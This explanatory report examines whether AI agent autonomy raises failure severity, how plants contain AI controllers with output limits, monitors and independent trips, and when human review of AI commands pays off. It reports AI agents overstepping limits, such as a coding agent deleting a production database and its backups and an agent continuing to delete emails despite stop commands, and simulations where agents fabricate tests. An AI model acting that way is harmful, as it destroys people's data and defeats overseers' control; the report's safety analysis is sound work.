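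In the 185 records of earlier research it reviewed, the paper also found comparatively strong evidence on agents that read data and diagnose faults. The evidence was much less complete for the more powerful agents that change configurations or run a control loop by themselves, and these are the agents for which the rule predicts the worst failures.

Other papers include autonomy in their measures of severity or impact. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) gives its own severity ratings to different agent failures, using the agent's autonomy as one of four criteria. *Recursive Governance* (2026), which concerns AI in finance, scores impact from 1 to 10. A system that only retrieves information scores 1, one that makes recommendations to an influential human decision-maker scores 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation scores 10. The framework then scores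 autonomy again as a separate component. Such scales may help a bank decide which agents to review first, but they cannot show whether autonomy makes failures worse, because a more autonomous agent would get a higher score even if it did the same damage.

*Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) comes closer to a test. It simulates agents with low, medium and high autonomy working on a database. The agents can optimise the database, delete or corrupt data, and run or fabricate tests. The paper measures how often they fail, break a constraint or recover from a failure. These measures bear on f and partly on q, but they do not distinguish an agent that deletes one record from one that deletes them all.

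### What incident databases leave out

Better analysis of the existing databases would not fill this gap. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* reports that neither of its two databases records how autonomous an agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. The researchers had to infer the level of autonomy in each case from news reports.

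News reports can be wrong about severity, especially in the first days. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in another incident monitor, mentions the deletion of all backups and "significant data loss". A researcher who scored the incident from that summary would probably count it as permanent destruction, while one who relied on Abdelwahab would count a disruption of a day or more, followed by full recovery.

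Causes are just as hard to code. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026), on the Kiro outage, includes Amazon's denial that AI was to blame, but also an automatic classification that lists AI as the main cause. A researcher who counted such labels would treat a disputed cause as established.

For infrastructure, the biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of physical cases. The Carnegie Mellon researchers say their collection consists mainly of software cases, and they describe no failure from 2025 or 2026 in which an AI agent mishandled industrial equipment. In the nearest example, which is older, an Australian telecommunications company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians where they weren't needed, even as staff tried to stop it. This wasted a lot of money but did not damage the network.

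The absence of industrial cases is weak evidence of safety. Failures that organisations catch internally rarely reach the public databases, and a plant's safety system is meant to catch failures before anyone outside notices. There may also be few agents with direct control of plants, so even a high failure rate would produce few incidents. Software failures are an uncertain guide to what would happen in a plant. A plant may have safeguards that PocketOS lacked, but its failures can also cause physical damage, such as a burst pipe, that restoring a backup would not repair.

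### What a real test would need

A test of the rule would first need a severity score that does not depend on autonomy. Assessors could record the financial loss, the number of people affected and the time to recovery without knowing whether a person had approved the action. They should probably score permanence separately. Stix and colleagues distinguish severity from persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. But when they plotted 12 scenarios of lost control, they used economic impact as a stand-in for both, on arbitrary scales from 0 to 100.

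Comparing failure rates would also require knowing how often people use each kind of agent. Suppose people had given low-autonomy agents 1 million tasks and high-autonomy agents 18 million. The 6 cases of "no timely intervention" among low-autonomy agents would then be 6 per million tasks, and the 54 among high-autonomy agents would be 3 per million, half the rate. If both kinds had received the same number of tasks, the high-autonomy rate would be nine times as high as the low-autonomy rate. The databases lack the usage data needed to tell which kind of agent has the higher rate.

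Even a complete count of deployments would not be enough to compare severity, because the records also leave out small failures. If newspapers covered only losses above $100,000, an agent that caused a thousand losses of $100 and one of $1 million would have the same newspaper record as an agent that caused a single loss of $1 million. Yet the average failure would cost about $1,100 for the first agent and $1 million for the second.

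Logs of whole runs include mistakes that never became news. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, using the AI model Claude to read each log in full and trace the failure to its origin. The first error typically came 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of the runs, the log contained evidence of the error before the final failure, but in most of those no agent acted on it. Returning the agent to its state before the error would have been enough to fix the problem in only 35 of the 95 runs. These figures suggest that an unsupervised agent's early mistake can go uncorrected for much of a run, though they can't show how often agents fail because the sample contains only failures.

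The last requirement is matched tasks. The Carnegie Mellon researchers propose keeping the model and the task the same while varying how people work with the agent, then checking whether the user could have seen, stopped or undone each failure. To separate the effects of autonomy from those of authority, an experimenter would also have to vary the agent's permissions independently. Testing two levels of each on a copy of the PocketOS system would give four versions of the same task.

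| | A person must approve each change | The agent acts by itself |
|---|---|---|
| The token works only for web domains | The deletion fails, even if the person approves it | The deletion fails |
| The token works for the whole account | The deletion goes ahead only if the person approves it | The deletion goes ahead |

In this example, human approval matters only when the token grants too much access. Approval changes how many deletions happen, but each deletion destroys the same amount of data whether or not a person approved it. If most tasks turned out like this, autonomy would raise expected harm without making each failure more severe.

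Some tasks would probably turn out differently. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent called OpenClaw start deleting her emails in bulk and continue despite the stop commands she sent from her phone. It had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and ended the process. The damage grew the longer the agent ran, so the same permissions could have led to a much smaller or larger loss. A fair test would need tasks of this kind as well as tasks where a single command does all the harm.

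## Output limits and independent safety systems

A dangerous plant can run on an unreliable controller if other equipment restricts the controller's commands and stops the process when something goes wrong. Process engineers already design plants this way because ordinary controllers fail too, and AI gives them more reason to do so. Adelard thinks it very unlikely that anyone could gain enough confidence in a trained model by examining it. The safety case for using one in a nuclear plant would therefore have to rest mainly on the system around the model.

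### From output limits to containment

Suppose an AI controls the tank from the earlier examples. The tank has a base of 10 square metres, and its rim is at four metres. The water is normally two metres deep, and a safety switch sits at 3.5 metres. If the switch has failed and nothing draws water, the inlet valve's full flow of 4 cubic metres a minute will make the tank overflow from its normal level in five minutes.

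The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the controller's output. A few lines of ordinary software between the AI and the valve can reduce any command above 25 per cent to 25 per cent. A mechanical stop on the valve has the same effect and keeps working if the software crashes. With a maximum flow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the tank takes 20 minutes to overflow. The limit applies to every command, so engineers don't have to predict the AI's mistakes.

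A second kind of limit restricts how fast the output can change. This is useful with AI because, as Adelard notes, a trained model can be very sensitive to noise in its inputs and may make its output oscillate when the process is steady. Suppose the valve can open by at most 10 percentage points a minute. It then takes ten minutes to open fully from closed, and the tank overflows after ten minutes instead of five. The valve should still close fast, because the same limit on closing would be dangerous. A fully open valve would take ten minutes to shut and let in another 20 cubic metres, enough to fill the space between the normal level and the rim.

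Limits on individual outputs can miss dangerous combinations of outputs. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016), a guide to changes in the process industry's standard for safety systems, mentions two gas valves that could cause dangerous pressure fluctuations if both closed at once. An interlock, which blocks an action under certain conditions, can prevent this, for instance by keeping the second valve from closing while the first is shut. According to *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, interlocks block such commands from both operators and the control system, and release automatically once the condition has passed.

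The next safeguard is a monitor, a simple program that watches the process and takes control away from the AI when the process nears a dangerous state. It can then give control to a proven controller. The monitor and that controller are still part of the control system.

If the output limits also fail, an independent safety system shuts the process down. On the tank, the switch at 3.5 metres closes a separate shut-off valve. Engineers call this a trip, and HSE advises against trips that reset themselves unless there is good justification. If the tank's trip reset itself, the shut-off valve would reopen as soon as the level fell, and the faulty controller would start filling the tank again.

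A shutdown that only has to close a valve or cut the power is more dependable than one that needs emergency cooling to keep running. HSE counts the power and other supplies that such cooling needs as part of the safety system, because the cooling fails without them. Technicians also have to bypass safety systems for repairs and tests. Derbyshire reports that the second edition of the IEC 61511 standard requires plants to set a maximum time for each bypass and to protect the process by other means during it.

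Physical relief and containment need no software. An overflow pipe can carry water from the top of the tank to a drain, and a relief valve on a pressure vessel opens when the pressure exceeds its setting. A bund, a wall around a tank, holds whatever spills. Relief reduces expected harm by lowering q, the chance that an error gets past every safeguard. A bund doesn't make overflows less frequent, but it lowers S, the harm each one does. HSE prefers simple technology to complex, and does not accept highly reliable electronic protection as a reason to neglect measures such as relief valves and bunds.

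### How an operator could justify using AI

In Britain, the operator of a nuclear plant has to show that its risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that reducing them further would cost far more than it was worth. Adelard identifies three claims an operator could make about an AI component: that the plant can tolerate its failures, that other components prevent those failures from causing a hazard, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. It expects most real cases to combine them.

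A plant can tolerate an AI's failures if every output the AI can produce is safe. Nobody then has to recognise a wrong output, because the plant carries on as normal either way. But engineers have to show that every permitted combination of values is safe, which is feasible only when the outputs are simple or physical barriers confine them. The operator must also explain why the AI does the job better than a conventional controller, since a random number generator restricted to the same safe range would be just as harmless.

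The same claim can cover an AI with no connection to any safety function, such as one that looks for patterns in a plant's logs. Adelard still wants the claim carefully demonstrated in such cases, because people may act on the AI's results.

A fixed limit, such as a mechanical stop on a valve, also keeps working when the model changes. Adelard warns that retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data, so test results apply only to the version tested. For the same reason, Adelard would restrict models that keep learning after installation to jobs where the plant can tolerate anything they might do.

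In most uses of AI in a plant, some output could cause a hazard, so the operator has to claim that something other than the AI prevents it. That claim is only as strong as the monitors and safety systems it relies on.

The last claim is that the AI removes larger hazards than the ones that remain. A robot that works in a radioactive area, for example, spares a person the exposure. The argument fails if recovering from the robot's breakdowns exposes people to more danger than the original job did. Adelard also doubts that an AI with a marginal advantage on some inputs could qualify, especially if it brings new kinds of failure. An AI that detects faults early reduces the load on the protection systems, but this benefit may disappear if the AI also adds to the load by causing many unnecessary shutdowns.

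This claim is probably the hardest to support with numbers, because the operator has to estimate how often the AI will go wrong. A fixed limit that makes every output safe doesn't require that estimate, since it works at any error rate.

### Monitors and fallback controllers

A monitor only has to recognise that the process is approaching a dangerous state while there is still time to recover. It does not need to know the correct command. Adelard points out that if conventional software could work out the correct command for every input, the plant would use that software instead of the AI.

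The AI could adjust the tank's inlet valve freely while the water is below a set boundary. Above it, the monitor overrides the AI and a classic controller closes the valve. Suppose the monitor needs half a minute to confirm a high reading and the valve takes two minutes to close at a steady rate. At full flow, with nothing drawing water, the level rises 0.2 metres during the half-minute and another 0.4 metres while the valve closes. To keep the water below the safety switch at 3.5 metres, the boundary must therefore be no higher than 2.9 metres. Faster inflow or a slower valve would require a lower boundary.

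Adelard expects most monitors to hand over to a person, because a conventional system usually cannot do what the AI does. The tank is an easier case, because a classic controller may keep the water away from the rim even if it holds the level too imprecisely for good production. Adelard accepts that an existing non-AI system can provide some back-up if the monitoring and handover are suitable. Fallback controllers are thus most useful where AI improves on a proven method, since a function that no other system can perform stops when the AI fails.

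Adelard distinguishes monitors by what they check.

| Monitor | What it checks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Environment monitor | Whether the AI's inputs and surroundings are within the range it was designed for | That range can be very hard to define for complex data such as images |
| Health monitor | The AI's internal state, such as its confidence in an answer | The reading usually comes from the AI or depends on its outputs, so it may share the AI's faults |
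| Behaviour monitor | Whether the AI's outputs stay within bounds known to be safe | It cannot recognise every wrong output, and tight bounds also block useful ones |

An environment monitor for the tank could check that the water temperature and the level reading are within their normal ranges. A camera system is much harder to monitor because, although its designers may know that it works only in good light, a program can't easily decide whether a picture is good enough. One solution is to change the surroundings, for instance by installing more lamps and a light sensor. Another is to train a second model to recognise unfamiliar pictures, but that model depends on its own training data and can miss things for the same reasons as the first. Adelard concludes that plants should not rely heavily on monitors of this kind at present.

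A more basic problem with health monitors is that a model reporting 99 per cent confidence is not necessarily right 99 times in 100. Adelard warns engineers not to use such figures as probabilities in reliability calculations. Low confidence may still be a useful reason to hand over control, but high confidence is weak evidence that the model is working properly, since a fault that causes a wrong answer may also cause the high confidence.

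Behaviour monitors are most dependable where engineers can state the safe limits in simple physical terms, such as a water level or a robot's range of movement. They become harder to build as the number of outputs grows and the safety of each depends on the others. Adelard thinks some AI systems may behave in ways so complex that only another AI, perhaps a simpler one, could monitor them. The plant's operators would then need a reason to trust the second AI too.

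In some jobs, conventional software can check the AI's whole answer before anyone uses it. Engineers can test a design the AI proposes with an established physical model, or try out a proposed sequence of actions on a digital twin, which is a simulation of the plant. The AI can then be useful even if 999 of the thousand designs it proposes are bad, because the engineers need only find the good one. The protection is only as good as the check, because a plan that causes a hazard will pass if the simulation leaves that hazard out.

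### What tight limits cost

The 25 per cent limit on the tank's valve prevents a quick flood, but it may also let the tank run dry. If the plant draws 3 cubic metres a minute at its busiest and only 1 comes in, the tank will be empty in ten minutes, even if the AI does everything right.

The plant could make the limit conditional, allowing full flow only while a meter shows that the plant is drawing water. This would restore most of the AI's usefulness, but the tank's safety would depend on the meter. If the meter wrongly showed heavy use, the limit would allow full flow while the plant was drawing little water. Loosening a limit therefore makes safety depend more on the monitor and the safety system behind it.

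Adelard describes the general problem as finding settings that are both safe and effective. The plant's normal operating conditions should fall within both the range where the AI is safe and the range where it does its job well. Both ranges are hard to map because trained models often perform unevenly. A model can do well at two temperatures and badly at one between them. An operator could allow the AI to act only on inputs that engineers have already tested, but this would remove much of its ability to deal with new situations, which is one of the main reasons for using AI.

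The trade-off is mildest when the AI only fine-tunes a process. If engineers have shown that every setting between two values is safe, an AI can search that range for the setting that uses the least energy, and a bad choice only wastes some energy. Tight limits are a much bigger problem for an AI that has to respond to emergencies, because they may block the action it needs to take.

### Layers of protection and shared faults

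Engineers can use a layer-of-protection analysis to estimate the combined effect of several safeguards. They multiply the frequency of a fault by the probability that each protection layer fails to stop it.

Suppose a control fault occurs once every 10 years, and two independent, fairly ordinary safety layers each fail 1 time in 100. The expected accident rate is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year, or one accident every 100,000 years. Together, the two layers reduce the rate by a factor of 10,000.

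This calculation assumes that the layers fail independently. Suppose instead that a shared fault, such as a power failure, defeats both layers in 1 case out of 1,000, and that their failures are still independent in the other 999.

**Accidents per year = 0.1 × (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01) ≈ 0.00011**

The result is eleven times worse, even though the shared fault is ten times rarer than a failure of either layer alone. The shared fault also changes which improvements are worth making.

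| Protection | Accidents per year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
| The same layers with a shared fault | 0.00011 | About 9,100 years |
| Shared fault, with one layer made ten times more reliable | 0.000101 | About 9,900 years |
| Shared fault, with a third layer that it does not affect and that fails 1 time in 10 | 0.000011 | About 91,000 years |

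Making one of two safety layers ten times more reliable hardly helps if the same fault can still disable both. Adding a third layer helps far more, even an unreliable one, as long as that fault doesn't affect it. This is a good reason to keep an overflow pipe on a tank that already has two electronic safeguards.

Shared faults often have ordinary causes. The first edition of the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) tells designers to consider whether material that plugs a relief valve could also plug the safety system's sensors. HSE also lists shared power supplies, rooms, wiring routes and maintenance procedures as causes. Its remedies include physical separation and the use of different technologies, manufacturers or software.

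AI adds less visible connections between systems that are meant to be independent. If a plant trains both its controller and its monitor on the same faulty data, both may misread the same situation. Designers could train each on a different part of the data, or present the data in a different order, but Adelard warns that the effects are unpredictable and that every version needs its own tests. Such small variations also do little about earlier errors, such as a forgotten requirement. Adelard also expects ready-made industrial products to contain increasing amounts of code written by language models. Two safeguards from different manufacturers could then share a mistake if the same model helped write both, though how often this will happen is unknown.

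The result in the table depends mostly on the probability of a shared fault, which is usually the least certain number in the analysis. IEC 61511 requires designers to assess shared faults but allows them to do so without numbers. IEC also acknowledges that many systematic causes of failure, such as design mistakes, can currently be judged only qualitatively. An estimate of one accident in 100,000 years is therefore much less reliable than it seems unless there is good evidence that the layers are independent.

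### Safety integrity levels

Engineers grade the reliability of safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL. For functions that act only when needed, IEC 61511 uses these levels:

| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
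| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

Each layer in the calculation above fails 1 time in 100, the best that SIL 1 allows. A SIL applies to the whole safety function, from sensor to valve, so a SIL 3 sensor connected to an unreliable valve does not make a SIL 3 function. HSE therefore requires engineers to check the complete function even when each part has a certificate.

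Reliability also depends on regular tests, because a safety switch can break without anyone noticing until it is needed. Suppose a switch develops a hidden fault once every 50 years on average. If technicians test it every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the switch is out of order about 1 per cent of the time. If they test the same switch every five years, it is out of order about 5 per cent of the time and lets through about five times as many overflows.

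SIL 4 functions are rare in the process industry. IEC tells designers to avoid them where reasonably practicable, because that level of performance is hard to achieve and maintain over the life of a plant. Designers should first consider making the process safer or adding more layers of protection. They can also combine functions, for example a SIL 2 system and a SIL 1 system where the plant needs SIL 3.

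Designers can claim much less reliability for an ordinary control system. Under the first edition of IEC 61511, they must assume that a control system not built to the standard fails dangerously at least 0.00001 times an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so this is about 0.088 failures a year, or one every 11 years. The example's rate of one control fault every 10 years is therefore close to the lowest a designer could assume. To claim a lower rate, a company has to treat the controller as a safety system, which takes more work.

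The control system can also count as a protection layer, for instance when a separate control loop responds to a fault elsewhere. The first edition allowed designers to assume that such a layer reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. Derbyshire reports that the second edition allows a factor of exactly 10, but lets designers count at most one layer within the control system if that system caused the fault, and at most two if the fault began elsewhere. The second edition dates from 2016, with an amendment in 2017, and IEC (2026) still sells it as part of a collection of standards.

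These rules make it easier to add AI to a plant, because designers who follow them already assume that the controller will fail. They do not guarantee that an AI will fail as rarely as the designer assumed. The lowest rate a designer may assume is one dangerous failure in 11 years, and an AI controller could fail much more often.

If the AI makes a dangerous error once a month, simple multiplication with the same two layers and the same shared fault gives about 0.013 accidents a year, or one every 76 years, compared with one every 9,100 years before. This estimate is rough because HSE puts safety systems that have to act more than once a year in a different category. Engineers rate those systems by their dangerous failures per hour instead of their chance of failing each time they are needed. A company that replaces a classic controller with an AI may therefore need to reassess its safety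 system, even if the system itself hasn't changed.

### Guidance and standards for AI

CISA and partner agencies wrote in December 2025 guidance that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants, because the models may be too unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. The agencies are less strict about smaller predictive models. They say some modern controllers already use these models for tasks that include keeping a process in a known safe state.

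The guidance also recommends restricting an AI's authority through the design of the network. The plant should send data out to the AI, preferably through a one-way connection, without giving the AI permanent access back in. This can work for a model that predicts when a pump will need repair, because the model needs the pump's vibration readings but doesn't need to operate the pump. An attacker who took over the model would have no direct route from it to the plant's controls. This design cannot work for an AI that has to move a valve itself. For active control, CISA and partner agencies recommend keeping a person in the loop, partly because AI may be too slow for some industrial processes.

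Operators should also be able to run the plant without the AI. The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a way back to conventional automation or manual control, and they advise operators to decide beforehand how poorly the AI must perform before the plant switches. Plants should add the AI's possible failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety procedures. Equipment suppliers make this harder when they build AI into devices that need an internet connection to work. The agencies suggest contracts that let the operator turn such features off. Manual fallback also requires staff who still know how to run the plant, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode those skills.

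The guidance is voluntary, and formal standards are still developing. CISA and partner agencies note that most international AI standards were written for office and business computing. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) is an exception. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions.

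The tank with its separate switch belongs to the second category, which is the easiest to fit into existing rules because the part that must work in an emergency contains no AI. Putting AI inside the switch would be much harder to justify because the switch has to act after other safeguards have failed. Engineers would need evidence that the model works in rare situations, for which there may be little training data.

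The 2024 report offers guidance but sets no requirements. In May 2024, ISO/IEC registered a project to write requirements for the same three uses. The British standards body BSI describes the planned series as a guide for developers who build AI into safety functions.

The older standards were written for conventional software. According to Derbyshire, the second edition of IEC 61511 covers safety programs only if they are fixed or use restricted programming languages. Program blocks written in a general-purpose language fall under IEC 61508, the broader standard from which IEC 61511 derives. A trained model would presumably have to meet IEC 61508 too. Its current edition dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the next one.

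## How human approval changes expected harm

A person who checks an AI's commands is another protection layer, and can fail like any other. But unlike an overflow pipe, which rarely interferes with normal operation, a reviewer can also cause harm by rejecting a command that the plant needed. Human approval therefore reduces expected harm only if it prevents more harm than it causes.

### When review reduces harm

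*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a simple way to decide whether a person or a machine should detect faults. The method weighs each one's misses and false alarms by how serious they are and by how often faults occur. The same reasoning works for a person who reviews an AI's commands. Let p be the share of commands that are bad, d the share of bad commands the reviewer catches, and o the share of good commands the reviewer wrongly overrides.

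The reviewer catches a bad command in a fraction p × d of all cases, and each catch avoids the harm that command would have done. In a fraction (1 − p) × o, the reviewer overrides a good command, which does harm of its own. Review reduces expected harm if

**p × d × (harm of a bad command) > (1 − p) × o × (harm of a wrong override)**

Suppose an AI issues 1,000 commands a year, the reviewer wrongly overrides one good command in 1,000, and a wrong override does as much harm as a bad command.

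| Bad commands (p) | Catch rate (d) | Bad outcomes without review | Bad commands the reviewer misses | Wrong overrides | Bad outcomes with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 10 | 1 | About 1 | About 2 |
| 0.1% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | About 1 | About 1.5 |

With the less reliable AI, review prevents most of the harm. The more reliable AI makes a tenth as many errors, but the reviewer catches a smaller share of them, because people tend to miss more errors when they are rare. Reviewing this AI's commands increases the expected harm. At this reviewer's rates, review helps only if more than about 0.2 per cent of commands are bad.

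A bad command and a wrong override seldom do equal harm, though. In the earlier tank example, an overflow cost $500,000 and a batch of spoiled product $1,000. If the one bad command in 1,000 causes an overflow and a wrong override spoils a batch, the expected cost without review is $500,000 a year. With a reviewer who catches half the errors, it is $250,000 from missed overflows plus about $1,000 from wrong overrides. At these error rates, review reduces expected harm when a bad command does more than about twice as much harm as a wrong override.

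Wrongly overriding a program sometimes does more harm than approving a bad proposal. If a program proposes cutting power to one district to save the rest of the grid, an operator who refuses may black out the whole region. For human review to be worthwhile in such cases, operators would need to catch a much larger share of bad proposals or wrongly override far fewer good ones.

An operator who wants to stop reviewing an AI needs evidence that its errors are rare enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which studies the time that AI saves, gives a rule of thumb. If review is worthwhile only above an error rate q, the operator should see about 3/q audits without an error before stopping. For a threshold of 0.2 per cent, that is 1,500 audits. If the true error rate were at that threshold, all 1,500 would be clean only about 5 per cent of the time. The rule assumes that audits find every error.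 If they find only half, the operator needs 3,000 clean audits.

### Strict and lenient reviewers

An override rate of one in 1,000 may be optimistic. In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people followed an automated aid's advice on which way to manoeuvre 75.3 per cent of the time when it was right and 56.6 per cent when it was wrong. If each rejection counts as an override, the share of bad commands overridden, d, is about 43 per cent, and the share of good commands overridden, o, is about 25 per cent. If approving a bad command and overriding a good one do equal harm, a reviewer with these rates would help only if more than 36 per cent of the commands were bad.

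More suspicious reviewers can catch more errors, but they also reject more good commands. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models as overseers, illustrates its measures with a reviewer that rejects 99 per cent of errors and 58 per cent of correct recommendations. If 10 of 1,000 commands were bad, this reviewer would stop nearly all of the bad ones and about 574 good ones.

A reviewer should reject a command when the chance that it is bad, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the chance that it is good, multiplied by the harm of overriding it. If the two harms are equal, the reviewer should reject any command that is more likely to be bad than good. On the tank, where an overflow does 500 times as much harm as a spoiled batch, the reviewer should reject a command with even a 1 per cent chance of causing an overflow.

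Better evidence can help a reviewer catch more errors without becoming more suspicious. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI model that reviewed drafts containing wrong figures. The model corrected the figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it had not looked at such a line. The experiment involved only one AI reviewer, but a person who sees the AI's proposed command without the readings behind it also lacks evidence that could expose an error.

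Reviewing fewer commands can also help. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for software built around AI agents, warns that review gets worse when requests are too frequent or leave too little time. It recommends fixed checkpoints for certain actions, and extra reviews when the system detects unusual behaviour or rising costs.

Suppose an AI issues 10,000 commands, 10 of them bad, and an automatic filter sends 1,000 of the commands to a reviewer, including 8 of the bad ones. If the reviewer still catches half of the bad commands they see and wrongly overrides one good command in 1,000, they would stop about 4 bad commands and override about 1 good one. Without the filter, the same reviewer would check all 10,000 commands, stopping about 5 bad ones and overriding about 10 good ones.

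| | Bad commands that take effect | Wrong overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Review of all 10,000 commands | 5 | About 10 | About 15 |
| Review of the 1,000 selected commands | 6 | About 1 | About 7 |

The selected commands are eight times as likely to be bad as the average command, so each review is more likely to catch a bad one. The reviewer also has only a tenth as many commands to check, which could raise the catch rate further. But the two bad commands the filter misses reach the plant without human review, so the filter needs testing too.

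### Enough time to intervene

A reviewer who spots an error too late has not prevented it. For a person who intervenes after a command takes effect, the condition is

**time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until the damage is done**

In *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) turn this condition into a test for chemical plants. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.) They allow five minutes for diagnosis in a simple process with a clear alarm and ten in a complex one. As a rule, operators should need no more than half the time the process allows. The time to notice a problem depends on how the plant detects it, so if operators would discover it only on rounds every four hours, the analyst has to count at least four hours.

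Suppose the tank's inlet valve sticks open, and the operator needs one minute to notice the alarm, five to diagnose the fault and one to close another valve from the control room. At a flow of 1 cubic metre a minute, the tank overflows after 20 minutes. The operator needs seven minutes, less than half of that, and counts as a safeguard. With a larger valve that lets in 4 cubic metres a minute, the tank overflows after five minutes, before the operator has finished diagnosing the fault. The larger valve therefore raises both q, the chance that safeguards miss the error, and S, the harm that follows.

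An average response time that meets the deadline is not enough, because some crews are much slower than others. The NRC recommends using a lognormal distribution for response times, which allows for these slow crews. Suppose half of all crews respond within eight minutes, but one in twenty takes more than 18. Under this distribution, about a third of crews would be too late if they had ten minutes, even though the typical crew would have two minutes to spare. If they had 20 minutes, about 3 per cent would be too late. The NRC also counts the time until the plant reaches a safe condition, which can be well after the operator has acted.

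Noticing an error also does no good unless it is then corrected. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of AI agents. In 31 per cent of them, something flagged a problem but no response removed the error. Those were software agents, but the point also holds for human reviewers, so d should count only the errors that a reviewer catches and corrects in time.

When a person must approve each command before it runs, a bad command does nothing until someone accepts it, so nobody has to rush to limit the damage. However, approval can take only as long as the process can wait for a good command. Monitoring with a veto and reviewing commands afterwards cause no delay, but they are less likely to prevent harm.

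| | Damage within seconds | Damage over hours |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Can stop a bad command, but only if the process can wait for good ones | Can stop a bad command, usually at little cost in delay |
| Monitoring with a veto | Comes too late to prevent the damage | Can limit the damage if the person notices soon enough |
| Review afterwards | Can only help prevent the next failure | Can limit the damage if the review takes place within hours |

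The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a person with the power to veto it would have had almost no chance of stopping it. Requiring approval before the deletion could have worked, because a routine task in a testing environment can wait for an answer. Grid balancing cannot pause for approval, so it has to be protected by limits and safety systems that act automatically.

In slower processes, severity also depends on when a person gets involved. If a wrong setting wastes $10,000 of material an hour, a person who notices after half an hour limits the loss to $5,000. If no one notices until a review at the end of an eight-hour shift, the loss is $80,000.

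Reviewing decisions afterwards lets one person cover many of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this kind of oversight scales well but detects individual harm late. It also requires a record of what the AI did, not only of what it predicted. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish it from real-time oversight because reviewers usually look for patterns over days or weeks, and their findings lead to changes such as retraining the model. It therefore mainly affects f, the frequency of future errors.

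### Errors that people and AI share

Two imperfect checkers can do well together if they miss different things. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) gives the example of a laboratory researcher who spots 80 per cent of hazards and an AI assistant that spots 70 per cent. If their errors are unrelated, 6 per cent of hazards (0.2 × 0.3) get past both. The benefit shrinks if the researcher ignores warnings, pays less attention because the AI is there, or has the same blind spots as the AI.

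| Situation | Hazards missed |
|---|---|
| The researcher works alone | 20% |
| Their errors are unrelated, and the researcher acts on every warning | 6% |
| Their errors are unrelated, but the researcher acts on only half the warnings | 13% |
| The researcher relaxes and misses 50% of hazards, but acts on every warning | 15% |
| The AI misses everything that the researcher misses | 20% |

If the researcher's and the AI's errors stayed unrelated and the researcher acted on every warning, the pair would miss more hazards than the researcher working alone only if the researcher became careless enough to miss over two-thirds of hazards.

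Radpour uses this reasoning to criticise a benchmark that classed AI models as unsafe for laboratories because they identified fewer than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour is right that a model that fails this test can still make a laboratory safer, but leaves false alarms out of the calculation, treating them as a nuisance rather than a danger. That may be reasonable when an alarm only makes a researcher look again. In a plant, however, a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary shutdown, which counts as harm under the review condition.

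Radpour's researcher and AI both look for hazards in the laboratory. A person who approves an AI's commands is instead looking for the AI's own mistakes. The relevant catch rate is therefore the share of the AI's actual mistakes that the person catches, and these may be harder to spot than errors a tester has planted. Radpour considers shared errors the most dangerous, such as when people accept a wrong output without question.

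Even an attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if they rely on the same faulty information as the AI. If the tank's level sensor sticks at 1.5 metres, the AI asks to open the valve, and an operator who looks at the same reading sees a good reason to agree. Approval gives no protection against this fault unless the operator has another way to check the level.

Safety regulators apply a strict test before they count a person as an independent safeguard. HSE would not accept an operator who relies on the control system's sensor and alarm, uses equipment that belongs to another safeguard, or has other demands on their time, according to its laboratory (HSL, 2016). An operator who stops a tank from overflowing by closing the safety system's shut-off valve would fail this test. Bridges and colleagues also refuse to count an operator as a safeguard against that operator's own mistake, because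 whatever caused the mistake, such as fatigue or a faulty instruction, may still be there.

### How analysts estimate human error

Most of the catch rates above are invented. For real operators, engineers use human reliability analysis, which estimates the probability that a person or crew will fail at a particular task. The NRC's method, IDHEAS-ECA, starts with a detailed description of the situation and identifies the tasks that must succeed. Each task can fail because people do not notice a problem, misunderstand it, choose the wrong response, carry it out badly or fail to coordinate with another team.

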